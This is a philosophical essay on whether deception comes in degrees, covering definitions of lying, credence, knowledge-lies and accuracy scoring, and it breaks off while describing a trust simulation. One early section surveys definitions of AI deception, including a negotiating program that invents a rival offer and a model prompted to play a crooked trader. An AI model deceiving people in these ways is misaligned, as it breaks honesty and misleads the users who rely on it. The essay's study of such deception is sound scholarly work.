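# Is deception all or nothing? Being fooled, being partly misled, and being moved by a machine one knows to be a machine

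## What it means to be deceived

To deceive someone is to lead them to believe something false. People do it by lying, by choosing which truths to tell, by wearing a uniform they have no right to, or by keeping quiet at the right moment. Philosophers since Augustine have asked what deception consists of and when it is wrong. AI researchers now need answers too, because people believe and act on statements produced by chatbots and other AI systems.

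Most accounts of deception assume that a person is either deceived or not. This seems harmless in the standard case, where a con artist tells a falsehood and the victim believes it completely. It seems more doubtful when a listener only becomes less sure of the truth, or when someone grows fond of a program while knowing that it is a program. Whether deception is all or nothing depends on how the word is defined, so the definition has to come first.

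The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This makes "deceive" what philosophers call a success verb. Like "cure", it applies only if a particular result comes about, which here is a false belief.

Lying, unlike deceiving, does not require that anyone end up with a false belief. If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework, and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has still lied, but she has deceived nobody. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner is asked where his comrade is hiding and says "in the cemetery", believing this to be false. By bad luck, the comrade is there. The prisoner lied, and his guards believed him, but he did not deceive them about the hiding place, because what they came to believe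 was true.

Deception also doesn't require a lie, or even a statement. A person can pack a suitcase in full view to make a thief think the house will be empty. True statements can deceive too. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went out with him last night.

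Some psychologists do not require deception to succeed. In 2004, Jaume Masip and colleagues defined it as a deliberate attempt "whether successful or not" to create or maintain a belief that the communicator thinks false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models, starts from this definition. By this definition, Sophie did deceive. The choice of definition affects whether researchers look for an attempt by the speaker or a false belief in the listener.

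### Eight kinds

Giving someone a new false belief is the most obvious way to interfere with what they believe, but there are others. In their 1977 paper *The Intent to Deceive*, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished four effects. The hearer may gain a false belief, keep a false belief he would otherwise have lost, lose a true belief, or fail to gain a true one. The deceiver can either bring about each effect or let it happen, which makes eight kinds.

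| Effect on the hearer | By act | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | An unmarried man wears a wedding ring, and a stranger concludes that he has a wife | A colleague reads that the chief executive resigned for his health; you know that the company forced him out, and you say nothing |
| Keeps a false belief | A child begins to doubt Santa Claus, so the parents leave a half-eaten biscuit by the fireplace | The parents never correct the child |
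| Loses a true belief | You distract a forgetful person on purpose, and the memory goes for good | You see the distraction coming and do not stop it |
| Fails to gain a true belief | You hide the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake | You know about the earthquake and do not mention it |

Chisholm and Feehan called the first two effects positive deception and the other two negative deception. Many philosophers accept that causing someone to keep a false belief is deception. Whether negative deception counts as deception is far more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that hiding a truth produces only ignorance. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, but not mistaken like someone who thinks it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

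If the objection is right, four of the eight kinds do not count as deception. The drawback of this strict view is that it does not count talking somebody out of a true belief as deception, even though doing so does real damage to what that person knows.

### Whether deception needs an intention

The traditional definition requires that the deceiver intend to deceive. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", does not require intention, so by that definition a white object under a red lamp deceives whoever looks at it. Steffi also deceives Paul when she announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves him expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Those who find this definition too broad say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him. According to Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, the "vast majority of thinkers" regard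 intention as necessary, though Chisholm and Feehan do not.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, also ask readers to look at the deceived instead of the deceiver. Carers give baby dolls to people with dementia to comfort them and prompt memories. The makers designed the dolls as toys, but many patients come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it. Among animals, deception can occur without anyone planning it. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat but has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible.

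These examples show that people can form a convincing false belief without anyone intending to cause it. They don't quite prove that this is *deception*, because a defender of the traditional definition will say that people were "misled" in the case of the dolls, as in Steffi's case. The disagreement is partly about which word to use.

If deception requires intention and a program has none, then only its makers or users can deceive, and if none of them meant to, nobody has deceived anyone. AI researchers have tried several ways to avoid this conclusion.

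One option is to keep intention but define it without reference to a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports such a definition from Ward and colleagues: an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy over an alternative. The test is to imagine that the outcome was guaranteed whatever the agent did. Suppose a negotiating program tells a buyer about a rival offer that does not exist, and imagine that the buyer would have believed in the offer whatever the program said. If another message would then have served the program equally well, the program chose the original message to produce the belief, and so intended it.

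*AI Deception*, a long survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), drops intention from the definition altogether. It counts a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender or could do so. Under its formal conditions, the receiver's belief need not be false. Sartre's prisoner meets these conditions, because the guards believed something he did not, acted on it and found their man, and he gained his release. Under the traditional definition he did not deceive them, so the survey has changed more than the requirement of intention.

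Others worry that such definitions are too broad. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate view of the facts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit, although nothing in the system chose the false report for its effect on anyone. He distinguishes this from a person who is told to read out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. On his account, a language model prompted to play a crooked trader is closer to the person reading the script than to an independent schemer.

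A buyer who falsely believes there is a rival offer is equally wrong whether a salesman, a program or a coin toss produced the claim. The dispute over intention is about who, if anyone, deceived the buyer. How much the buyer's belief changed is a separate question, and measuring it requires a finer scale than "believes" or "does not believe".

### Confidence and belief

The instrument is credence, a person's confidence in a claim on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Credence need not be a feeling. *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2022) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, who tied it to action, which in de Finetti's case meant betting. If you would regard 70 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, your credence in rain is 0.7.

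A belief is either true or false, but Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, describes a credence (a degree of confidence) as more or less accurate, and better the closer it is to the truth. He calls the inaccuracy that a hearer takes on by trusting a speaker "epistemic damage". This damage can be large or small, and it can occur without the hearer going from disbelief to belief.

It is hard to say how credence relates to plain belief. The obvious answer, that belief is just high credence (say, above 0.95), can make your beliefs contradict what you know even when your credences are coherent. Suppose a fair lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner. Your credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so on this account you believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together those beliefs entail that no ticket wins, but you know that one will.

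Philosophers disagree widely about what follows from this. Some say that belief requires credence 1, others that it requires a high credence that would stay high as one learned other things. Staffel, in her half of the exchange, holds that we use one kind of state to treat some things as true and reason from them, and another to treat other things as more or less likely. Clarke takes credence to be a generalisation of belief, as an ellipse is of a circle. *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes* suggests that there may be no ungraded belief, and compares belief to earthquakes, which vary in strength.

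Some work on deception has long allowed for degrees. Fehige and Wessels (2019), in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, say that deception can weaken a true belief or strengthen a false one, although they treat a false belief that arises or persists as the standard case. According to a note in Krauss, even Chisholm and Feehan mentioned that the extent of a deception depends on how firmly the victim comes to believe the falsehood.

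### Four things "not binary" can mean

The claim that deception is not a yes-or-no affair sounds like one claim. People use it for at least four:

- Confidence comes in degrees. A hearer's credence in a falsehood may rise from 0.2 to 0.5 without her quite believing it.
- One person can be wrong about some things and right about others. John, after Mary's answer, believes truly that Valentino has been ill and falsely that she has not seen him.
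- A share of an audience can fall for something. Some of the patients take the doll for a baby, and the carers do not.
- People can respond to a thing without believing anything false about it. Sharkey and Sharkey mention the audience at a magic show, who may know that they are watching a trick and enjoy it all the same.

Only confidence is plainly a matter of degree for one person and one claim. John is right about the illness and wrong about the date, so neither belief, taken separately, is a matter of degree. The share of an audience that is deceived does vary by degree, but it describes the group, not any one person in it. If three people in ten take a doll for a baby, those three may be completely deceived and the other seven not at all.

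The magic show is the awkward case because its audience may hold no false belief. If so, they are not deceived at all under the traditional definition. Calling them "slightly deceived" assumes that what happens to them lies on the same scale as being fooled, but it may be something else, such as enjoyment or habit. The media scholar Simone Natale, who rejects a binary understanding of deception, is concerned with effects of roughly this sort. Whether they belong on the scale has to be argued case by case.

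Two further scales concern the deceiver and are easy to confuse with these. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, describes the common picture of a spectrum that runs from outright lying through misleading and concealing to mere lack of transparency. This spectrum orders the deceiver's methods, and Lycan thinks a large and principled break interrupts it. Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, proposes that lying comes in degrees, measured by the gap between how strongly a speaker asserts something and how strongly he believes it. A barefaced liar can score high on Jung's measure without changing his listener's credence at all.

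### A cut-off or a scale

That leaves confidence, which varies by degree. On the threshold view, a person is still either deceived or not, depending on whether their confidence is high enough. On the graded view, a person can be more or less deceived, and no particular level of confidence marks where deception starts.

The threshold view can accept that credences exist, because many yes-or-no words depend on something that comes in degrees. One billionaire can be wealthier than another without being more of a billionaire. The philosopher Andrew Moon, whose argument Clarke and Staffel discuss, treats "tall" the same way. Height varies continuously, but in a given context a person is either tall or not. Billy can be taller than Sandy when both are short, so "taller" must compare their heights. "Deceived" could work the same way, with credence in place of height.

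Clarke replies that not every such word behaves like "tall". If the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet. "Parched" applies only to extreme thirst, yet one person can be more parched than another. By his test, "more deceived" seems to behave like "wetter", since it would be odd to say that Ruth was more deceived than Tom but not deceived. This is some evidence for the graded view, though how a word behaves in English is a weak guide to what happens in a listener's head.

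A numerical example shows how the two views differ. Suppose that belief begins at a credence of 0.8, and that a dealer falsely tells two customers that a car has never been in an accident. Ruth suspected otherwise, and her credence in the claim rises from 0.1 to 0.75. Tom had half assumed it already, and his rises from 0.78 to 0.82. On the threshold view, Tom is deceived and Ruth is not. Yet the dealer moved Ruth much further from the truth. If inaccuracy is scored as the square of the distance from the truth, which is one common method, hers rose by about 0.55 and Tom's by about 0.06.

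Krauss objects to definitions of lying that require the speaker to believe the statement false. He compares them to a law that defines theft as taking property worth at least $100. Such a law would raise the question of why taking $40 is not theft too, since it is the same wrong on a smaller scale. The objection also applies to definitions of when a listener is deceived, where a cut-off at 0.8 looks as arbitrary as one at $100.

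The graded view is also ambiguous, because "more deceived" could refer to how far a person's belief moved or to how far from the truth it ended up. Ruth moved further, but Tom ended up further from the truth, at 0.82 against her 0.75. A defender of the graded view has to say which measure she means. She must also say whether a shift of 0.01 counts, because if it does, nearly every falsehood that anyone half listens to deceives somebody a little.

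The best reply for the threshold view draws on Staffel's two kinds of state. If treating something as true differs from finding it likely, the line between Ruth and Tom is not arbitrary. Tom stops asking about accidents and reasons from what he believes, while Ruth, at 0.75, may still pay a mechanic to look underneath. If the two states do not differ, and belief is just a high degree of confidence, the cut-off is a convenience and the theft analogy holds. The hardest cases for the threshold view are what Roy Sorensen calls knowledge-lies, which are designed only to leave the hearer in doubt.

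## Lies that create doubt without creating belief

Roy Sorensen introduced knowledge-lies in a 2010 paper. By his definition, which Krauss quotes, an assertion is a knowledge-lie if and only if the speaker intends to prevent the hearer from knowing that it is untrue, but does not intend to deceive him into believing it. She only needs him to stop being sure of the truth.

Sorensen concluded that these lies do not deceive and are therefore less bad than ordinary lies. The conclusion fits his general account of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "just asserting what one does not believe". On that account, a liar need not intend to deceive anyone. The lie only has to be something a person who had heard nothing else might believe.

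He had already defended this account using the example of bald-faced lies, where both sides know the truth. A gambler's wife catches him with that afternoon's betting tickets, and he tells her that he was not gambling. Krstic (2021) remarks that the gambler is presumably not trying to make her believe him, since he should think that she already knows. If her beliefs don't change, he has not deceived her on either the threshold view or the graded view. Knowledge-lies are a harder case because they do change what the hearer thinks.

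### Ten men who say they are Spartacus

A scene in the 1960 film *Spartacus* fits the definition. The Romans have crushed a slave revolt and offer to spare the captives if they identify its leader. Before Spartacus can give himself up, another man stands and claims to be Spartacus. Then another does, and soon the whole crowd is shouting the same claim. None of them can expect the Romans to believe him in particular, but together they keep the Romans from knowing which man to believe.

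In a simplified example with ten captives, the real Spartacus speaks first. The Romans begin with no idea who he is, so their credence that any given man is Spartacus is 0.1. A captive in this example is 91 times more likely to say "I am Spartacus" if it is true than if it is false. A Bayesian, who revises credences by the rules of probability, therefore gives a man who has made the claim 91 times the weight of a man who has not.

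- After the real Spartacus confesses, the Romans' credence in him is 91/(91 + 9), or 0.91. Each of the other nine gets 0.01.
- When a second man makes the claim, each of the two gets 91/(91 + 91 + 8), or about 0.48.
- When all ten have made it, the claims cancel out and every man is back at 0.1.

The loss of accuracy is the sum of the squared distances from the truth for all ten men. After the confession, the total is (1 − 0.91)² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.009. After ten claims, it is (1 − 0.1)² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. For comparison, the table adds a case in which the captives fool the Romans outright, and the Romans put 0.91 on one of the wrong men.

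| State of the Romans | Credence in the real Spartacus | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| After his confession | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| After all ten claims | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Confident in the wrong man | 0.01 | 1.81 |

Ten claims have multiplied the error by a hundred and brought the Romans about halfway to being completely fooled. The factor depends on the scoring rule, and with a logarithmic rule, another common choice, it is about twenty-four. Krauss notes that philosophers argue over which rule is right, but on any acceptable rule the Romans' credence in the real Spartacus has become less accurate.

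Yet the Romans have no false belief about who Spartacus is, because they no longer have any belief about it. They aren't wrong about the speakers' honesty either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that what a liar essentially tries to fake is his own sincerity, but the Romans know that at least nine of these ten men are lying.

The simplest version of the threshold view implies that the Romans are deceived, even though the view seems to imply clearly that they are not. If belief is just credence above some cut-off, such as 0.8, then the Romans believe of each man that he is not Spartacus, since their credence in that is 0.9. One of those ten beliefs is false. This is the lottery puzzle again. But a Roman officer would say that any of the men could be Spartacus, not that he thought the real Spartacus was somebody else. To agree with him, a defender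 of the threshold view needs an account of belief as something other than high credence.

### A false reference for Dr Appendix

The captives spread the Romans' doubt over nine falsehoods, but another case from the debate involves only one. Dr Head is thinking of dismissing Dr Appendix for weak research, but does not want to unless he knows the research is weak, so he asks Dr Heart. If the research were good, Heart would certainly say so. If it is weak, Heart may tell the truth or cover for Appendix. The research is weak, and Heart says it is good.

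Suppose Head starts with a credence of 0.10 that the research is good, and thinks there is a one-in-six chance that Heart would cover for a weak colleague. Heart's answer is six times more likely if the research is good than if it is weak, so Head's odds that it is good rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a credence of 0.40. He still thinks the research is probably weak, but he no longer knows that it is, and Appendix keeps his job.

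Heart's knowledge-lie has worked. Staffel argued in a 2011 reply to Sorensen that standard cases like this do involve deception. The lie works by making Head more confident in a falsehood. His squared error has risen from 0.01 to 0.16, which is epistemic damage in Krauss's sense. Krauss finds Staffel's argument convincing for "the interesting cases".

Staffel allowed that some knowledge-lies do not deceive, but she thought these cases deviant. In some, it is incidental that the speaker lies. For instance, someone might shout a falsehood to drown out an announcement, when singing would have worked just as well. In others, it is incidental that the lie doesn't deceive.

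A test proposed by the philosopher Brian Skyrms would also count Heart's answer as deceptive. According to *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, he holds that a sender deceives when it benefits from a misleading signal, and that a signal misleads if it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state of affairs or raises the probability of a false one. Such a view has the advantage of covering animals such as fireflies, which have simply evolved to mislead, as Fallis and Lewis point out in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

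Skyrms's test is too broad as it stands. Suppose an honest guard then tells the Romans that one of the captives is not Spartacus. For each of the remaining nine, their credence that he is Spartacus rises from 0.10 to 0.11. Eight of those nine are the wrong man, so the guard has raised the probability of eight falsehoods by telling the truth. Scoring all the credences together avoids this result, because the total error falls slightly, from 0.90 to 0.89.

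### Whether the lie works through knowledge or confidence

Sorensen connected these lies to a larger thesis, that knowledge is the norm of practical reasoning, which means roughly that people should act on a claim only if they know it. If that is right, a liar ought to be able to change what people do by attacking either their knowledge or their beliefs.

Fallis (2011), in *What liars can tell us about the knowledge norm of practical reasoning*, denies that knowledge-lies support the thesis. He analyzes Sorensen's examples in Bayesian terms and argues that each lie changes behaviour by changing beliefs. He grants that one can imagine a lie that undermines knowledge without changing belief, but argues that such a lie could not change what anyone does.

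Head's policy is to dismiss Appendix only if he *knows* the research is weak, but his credence explains his decision equally well. If he thinks dismissing a good researcher is four times as bad as keeping a weak one, he should dismiss Appendix only if his credence that the research is weak is above 0.8. That credence fell from 0.9 to 0.6 after he spoke to Heart.

Sorensen might answer with a different version of the story, in which Head's credence stays at 0.9 but Heart's answer makes him realise that he does not know, and he holds back for that reason. Fallis could say that the lie still works by giving Head a belief about what he knows. But that belief would be true, so Heart would have changed Head's decision without making him more confident in any falsehood.

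Sorensen needs a case of this kind, but it is hard to build. If Heart's answer is good enough evidence to destroy Head's knowledge, it should also lower his confidence. If Head gives it no weight, it is unclear why he should stop thinking he knows.

### Where the cut-off falls

If Staffel is right about Head, the threshold view gets his case wrong. On that view, Heart did not deceive him, because he never came to believe that the research was good. A defender could lower the threshold to count more cases as deception, but it would be odd to lower it below 0.5, since a hearer could then count as believing a claim he thinks is more likely false than true.

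Even a cut-off of 0.5 has the problem raised by the car dealer's customers, Ruth and Tom. Suppose one liar moves a hearer's credence in a falsehood from 0.49 to 0.51, and another moves a hearer's from 0.01 to 0.49. Only the first counts as a deceiver, although the second did about twelve times as much damage, measured by squared error (0.24 against 0.02). The same problem arises at any other cut-off, with different credences.

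Repeated lies make the problem worse. Suppose six colleagues each give Head a weak, false endorsement of Appendix, and each endorsement is 1.5 times as likely if the research is good as if it is not. His credence rises from 0.10 to 0.46 after the first five and to 0.56 after the sixth. On the threshold view, only the sixth colleague deceived him, although all six did the same thing.

A defender of the all-or-nothing view can reasonably say that the six deceived him together, but then each of them contributed to the deception, and contributions can be larger or smaller. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer simulate a Bayesian agent to study how the damage done by lies depends on their severity and on how much the agent trusts the liar.

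Defenders of the threshold view have a better answer to the case of the two liars, which is that a yes-or-no word does not have to reflect the size of a change. For example, "killed" applies to an infection that ends a dying man's life but not to a fall that nearly kills a healthy man, even though the fall does more harm. "Deceived" may likewise describe only an outcome, leaving the amount of damage as a separate question.

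This also lets us accept Chisholm and Feehan's remark that the extent of a deception depends on the degree of belief it produces. Extent would then compare only people who are already deceived. A Head who was certain of the research would be more deceived than one at 0.85, but the actual Head, at 0.40, would not count as deceived.

The comparison with death works only if coming to believe something makes a real difference to the hearer, as it does on Staffel's account of belief. With a credence of 0.40, Head still has a reason to read Appendix's papers for himself, just as Ruth had a reason to pay a mechanic.

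### Lost knowledge as a different wrong

A defender can also argue that knowledge-lies do a different kind of harm. The objection to negative deception (the kind that removes or prevents a true belief) was that ignorance is not error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company called Lacuna erases its clients' memories of past relationships. This leaves the clients ignorant of part of their lives but does not deceive them. Perhaps the captives likewise make the Romans ignorant without deceiving them, though the Romans, unlike Lacuna's clients, have not given permission.

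The squared-error score cannot settle this, because it can be the same whether the Romans are mistaken or merely uncertain. After ten claims, they lean towards nobody and their error is 0.90. It would also be about 0.90 if they had narrowed the field to two men and put a probability of 0.67 on the wrong one and 0.33 on the right one. They would then lean towards the wrong man, and might well execute him first.

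"Ignorant" describes the Romans fairly but Head poorly, because it leaves out how Heart produced his doubt. Head asked a question, got a false answer and moved some way towards believing it. If Heart had persuaded him completely, nobody would hesitate to say that Heart deceived him, and Head reached 0.40 in the same way.

In *Knowledge-lies re-examined*, Krstic (2017) proposes a new definition of a knowledge-lie, on which it is meant to make the hearer stop trusting all testimony on the question, not to provide evidence for what the liar asserts. His example is a room full of obvious liars, in which you will trust no one. He argues that because such lies are not meant to be evidence for a falsehood, they are not meant to make anyone more confident in one, and so they are not intended to deceive.

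The captives could be doing this. In the earlier calculation, the Romans weighed each shout as a separate piece of evidence. But they might instead recognise the shouting as a joint performance and discard every claim, including the original confession. They would then have no idea which man to believe and would assign each a credence of 0.1. Both ways of reasoning produce the same credences and the same error of 0.90, so comparing the Romans' beliefs before and after the shouting could not show which one they used.

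An obvious objection to Krstic is that making a hearer less confident of a truth always makes him more confident of its denial, because credences have to add up to 1. When the Romans' credence that the real Spartacus is Spartacus drops from 0.91 to 0.1, their credence that he is one of the other nine men rises by 0.81. A captive who sees this can hardly say that he intended only the loss of trust.

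Krstic has two possible replies. One is that an effect can be certain without being intended. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt, but she does not drill in order to hurt. The other draws on a stricter definition of deceiving, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. It requires the victim's false belief to rest on evidence that the deceiver produced in order to cause that belief. Suppose that Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England. On this definition, Andrew has given Ben a false belief but has not deceived him. If this definition is right, a rise in credence that comes from throwing evidence away is not deception, however large.

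On that definition, Krstic has a good case that some knowledge-lies do not deceive. The case does not extend to Heart's lie, which works only because Head still gives his word some weight. Sorensen's definition therefore covers two different things. Heart's lie is ordinary deception that stops short of belief, and it ranks below a successful lie on a scale of deception. The captives, if they only want to make testimony useless, are sabotaging a source of information.

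That sabotage also does harm that none of the scores above includes, because squared error measures how far the Romans' credences are from the truth now, not whether they can still learn more later. Krstic links his cases to Kant's idea that if people allowed themselves to lie whenever they felt like it, nobody would believe statements in general. Before the shouting began, an honest witness who pointed out the real Spartacus might have raised the Romans' credence in the right man from 0.1 to 0.91. If she comes forward now and they have stopped trusting anyone on the question, their credence will stay at 0.1.

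## Speakers who are unsure of what they assert

Dr Heart knew that his colleague's research was weak, but many people who mislead others know much less about the facts. Trpin and colleagues imagine a television weather forecaster who wants to play golf tomorrow. His forecasting system gives a 30% chance of rain, so the honest summary is that it will probably be sunny. He announces that it will rain, hoping that viewers such as Larry will stay at home and leave the course empty.

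Trpin and colleagues predict that most people would call this a lie, though they did not ask anyone. It is not a lie under the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe that what he asserts is false. The forecaster doesn't quite believe that, since he expects a dry day but would not be astonished by rain. If he had announced a 50% chance of rain, a milder falsehood, it would have counted as a lie, because he is sure that this figure is wrong.

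The traditional definition of deception has the same gap, since it requires the deceiver to know or believe that the victim's new belief is false. Suppose Larry believes the forecast and wakes to sunshine. Someone intentionally gave him a belief that turned out to be false, but on a strict reading of the definition, nobody deceived him about the weather.

The forecast comes true on about three such days in ten. Larry's belief about the weather is then correct, like the guards' belief in Sartre's story, but he still mistakenly believes that the forecaster expected rain.

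Defenders of the traditional definition could say that a speaker who thinks a claim unlikely already believes it false, but they would then need to specify how unlikely the speaker must think it.

### More likely false than true

Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, considers two proposals by the philosopher Thomas Carson. The stricter one requires a liar to believe that his statement is false or probably false. Suppose Erwin asks Niels, "Is my cat dead?" Niels thinks there is a 60% chance that it is dead, but says no. If "probably" means something like a 75% chance, Niels has not lied, which seems wrong.

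Carson's looser proposal requires only that the speaker does not believe his statement. This covers Niels, but also a politician who has no idea what "LGBT" stands for and tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. The politician doesn't care whether his statement is true, so it is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Marsili, like many others, does not count that as lying.

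Marsili's own condition, which falls between the two, is that a speaker lies only if he thinks his statement is more likely to be false than true, that is, if his credence in it is below 0.5. The forecaster (0.3) and Niels (0.4) are therefore lying, and the politician, who has no opinion, is not. Trpin and colleagues adopt this condition and call a lie partial if the speaker's credence in the statement is below 0.5 but above 0.

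This cut-off also looks arbitrary, and Marsili is wary of treating 0.5 as a sharp line, since nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.49 and one of 0.51. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili holds that a speaker's insincerity comes in degrees but denies that one statement can be more of a lie than another. A forecaster who announces rain with a credence of 0.3 is less insincere than one whose credence is 0, but both are lying.

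Jung's measure, by contrast, makes lying itself a matter of degree. Marsili gives an example against the idea that only the size of the gap between assertion and belief matters. George, a politician, thinks it 75% likely that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He could say that Iraq certainly has them, which expresses a credence of 1, or that perhaps it does, which expresses about 0.5. Both statements are about 0.25 away from his own credence, but "certainly" seems more insincere, because "perhaps" sounds like ordinary caution. Jung could respond by subtracting the belief from the assertion, which gives 0.25 for "certainly" and −0.25 for "perhaps", but it is unclear what a negative degree of lying would be.

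Hedged statements also show that a speaker can deceive without lying. Marsili thinks Pablo does not lie if he tells Carmen that maybe it is raining in Madrid when he is certain it is dry there, because he has not committed himself to any claim about the weather. But Carmen may still come to believe that it could be raining and pack an umbrella.

### The damage a speaker expects

Krauss thinks that Marsili's condition leaves out people who deserve blame for the same reason as liars. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.51, and he knows that Larry's is 0.5. He announces that it will rain, and Larry, who takes him to be much surer than he is, raises his own credence to 0.8. The forecaster thinks rain slightly more likely than not, so he is not lying by Marsili's standard or by the traditional one. But he could see that Larry would end up far too confident.

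Krauss therefore replaces the belief requirement with what he calls the worse-off requirement. A speaker lies only if he expects that trusting him would make the hearer's credence less accurate. The speaker has to judge this by his own credence, because he doesn't know whether it will rain. Krauss assumes that a rational person regards his own credence as the most accurate one available to him, and therefore expects anyone who moves away from it to become less accurate.

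With squared error as the score, the expected damage is the squared distance between the hearer's credence and the speaker's after the statement, minus the squared distance before it. If the forecaster's credence is 0.51, moving Larry from 0.5 to 0.8 does an expected damage of (0.8 − 0.51)² − (0.5 − 0.51)², or about 0.08. For the original forecaster, whose credence is 0.3, the same move gives (0.8 − 0.3)² − (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.21. Krauss would blame both forecasters, and the original one more.

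Expected damage can differ a great deal from the damage the hearer actually suffers. When the forecaster at 0.3 moves Larry from 0.5 to 0.8, there are two possible results:

- If the day is dry, Larry's squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64, so he suffers damage of 0.39.
- If it rains, his error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, and the lie has made him more accurate by 0.21.

The forecaster's expected figure of 0.21 is the average of these, weighted by his own credences (0.7 × 0.39 − 0.3 × 0.21). It is a good guide to how much to blame him, since he chose to speak before he knew the weather. But the actual damage to Larry's beliefs depends on whether it rained.

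Jung objects that Krauss's requirement excludes bald-faced lies, since they leave nobody worse off. This seems to overlook that Krauss deliberately made the requirement depend on what would happen *if* the hearer trusted the speaker. If the gambler's wife believed her husband's denial, her beliefs would become less accurate, so his denial meets the requirement even though she doesn't believe it.

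An anonymous referee gave Krauss a more troublesome case. A speaker has a credence of 0.6 in some claim and knows that her hearer's is 0.9. She thinks he is overconfident, so she tells him that the claim is false, knowing that this will lower his credence only to about 0.6. She has asserted something she thinks is more likely false than true, but she expects to make him more accurate. Krauss replies that she does not intend to deceive him and that most philosophers would not call this a lie. If it does seem to be a lie, he accepts that his account excludes it, because the account captures many other cases that the traditional one leaves out.

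### Benton's counterexamples

Benton (2018) argues in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* that the worse-off requirement fails even on Krauss's own terms. Benton's cases are abstract, but an example about a bridge makes them easier to follow.

Suppose that a speaker is certain that the bridge is open and knows that her hearer is certain that it is closed. If she tells him that it is closed, she is plainly lying, but she can't expect to make him less accurate, because he is already as wrong as he can be. So lying doesn't require the speaker to expect that she will make her hearer less accurate.

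If the hearer's credence that the bridge is open were 0.1 instead of 0, the same statement could make him slightly worse off, so it would meet Krauss's requirement. Benton objects that the speaker says the same thing in both cases and is equally certain that it is false, so both statements should be lies if either is. Krauss had complained that the belief requirement draws an arbitrary line between similar cases, and Benton shows that Krauss's replacement does too.

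Benton's other counterexample involves an honest speaker. She and her hearer each have a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is open. She tells him that it is, and expects his credence to rise a little, perhaps to 0.9. By her own standard he will then be too confident, so she expects damage of 0.1² = 0.01. Krauss offers the worse-off requirement only as a necessary condition for lying, so he need not call her a liar. But he also uses expected damage to explain why liars deserve blame. A liar who is certain that the bridge is open, and expects to lower a hearer's credence that it is open from 0.1 to 0.094, expects about the same damage. Krauss's explanation therefore makes the two speakers about equally to blame, although one of them is trying to tell the truth.

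The case of the certain hearer also shows a problem with grading deception only by how far a lie changes someone's credence. Keeping a person in error is one of Chisholm and Feehan's kinds of positive deception, but it needn't change his credence at all. We could instead compare his credence after the lie with what it would have been if the speaker had told the truth. This helps in ordinary cases, where an honest answer might have changed his mind. It doesn't help with Benton's hearer, because a Bayesian whose credence is exactly 0 will not change it whatever anyone tells him. The speaker has still lied to him, even though the lie made no difference to his credence.

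This is a good reason not to define lying by damage. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili answers Krauss by separating two wrongs. All lies break a norm of sincerity, and the breach is more severe the less likely the speaker thinks the statement is to be true. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and expected damage can measure how bad an attempt is, though Marsili thinks Benton's cases show the measure needs refining. On this account, the forecaster at 0.51 is a borderline case of lying, which seems right. We can still blame him for making Larry overconfident.

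### Eleven coins and a magician

Krauss, Benton and Marsili discuss single statements, but Larry watches the forecast every night and can check it against the weather. Trpin and colleagues built their simulation to find out how much damage lies do over time, when the hearer can learn whom to trust.

A magician has eleven coins that look the same. One never lands heads, the next lands heads 10% of the time, and so on up to a coin that always does. He picks one and tosses it 500 times. The player has to work out which coin it is, and begins by giving each the same probability. Each round has four steps:

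1. The magician predicts heads or tails.
2. The player revises her credences in light of the prediction, according to how much she trusts him.
3. She sees how the coin lands and revises her credences again.
4. Her trust goes up if the prediction was right and down if it was wrong.

Her trust is a number between 0 and 1. It equals the number of correct predictions plus one, divided by the total number of predictions plus two, so it starts at 0.5. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the magician always predicts tails. If the first three tosses happen to be tails, her trust rises to 0.8. If the next seven are heads, it falls to 0.33.

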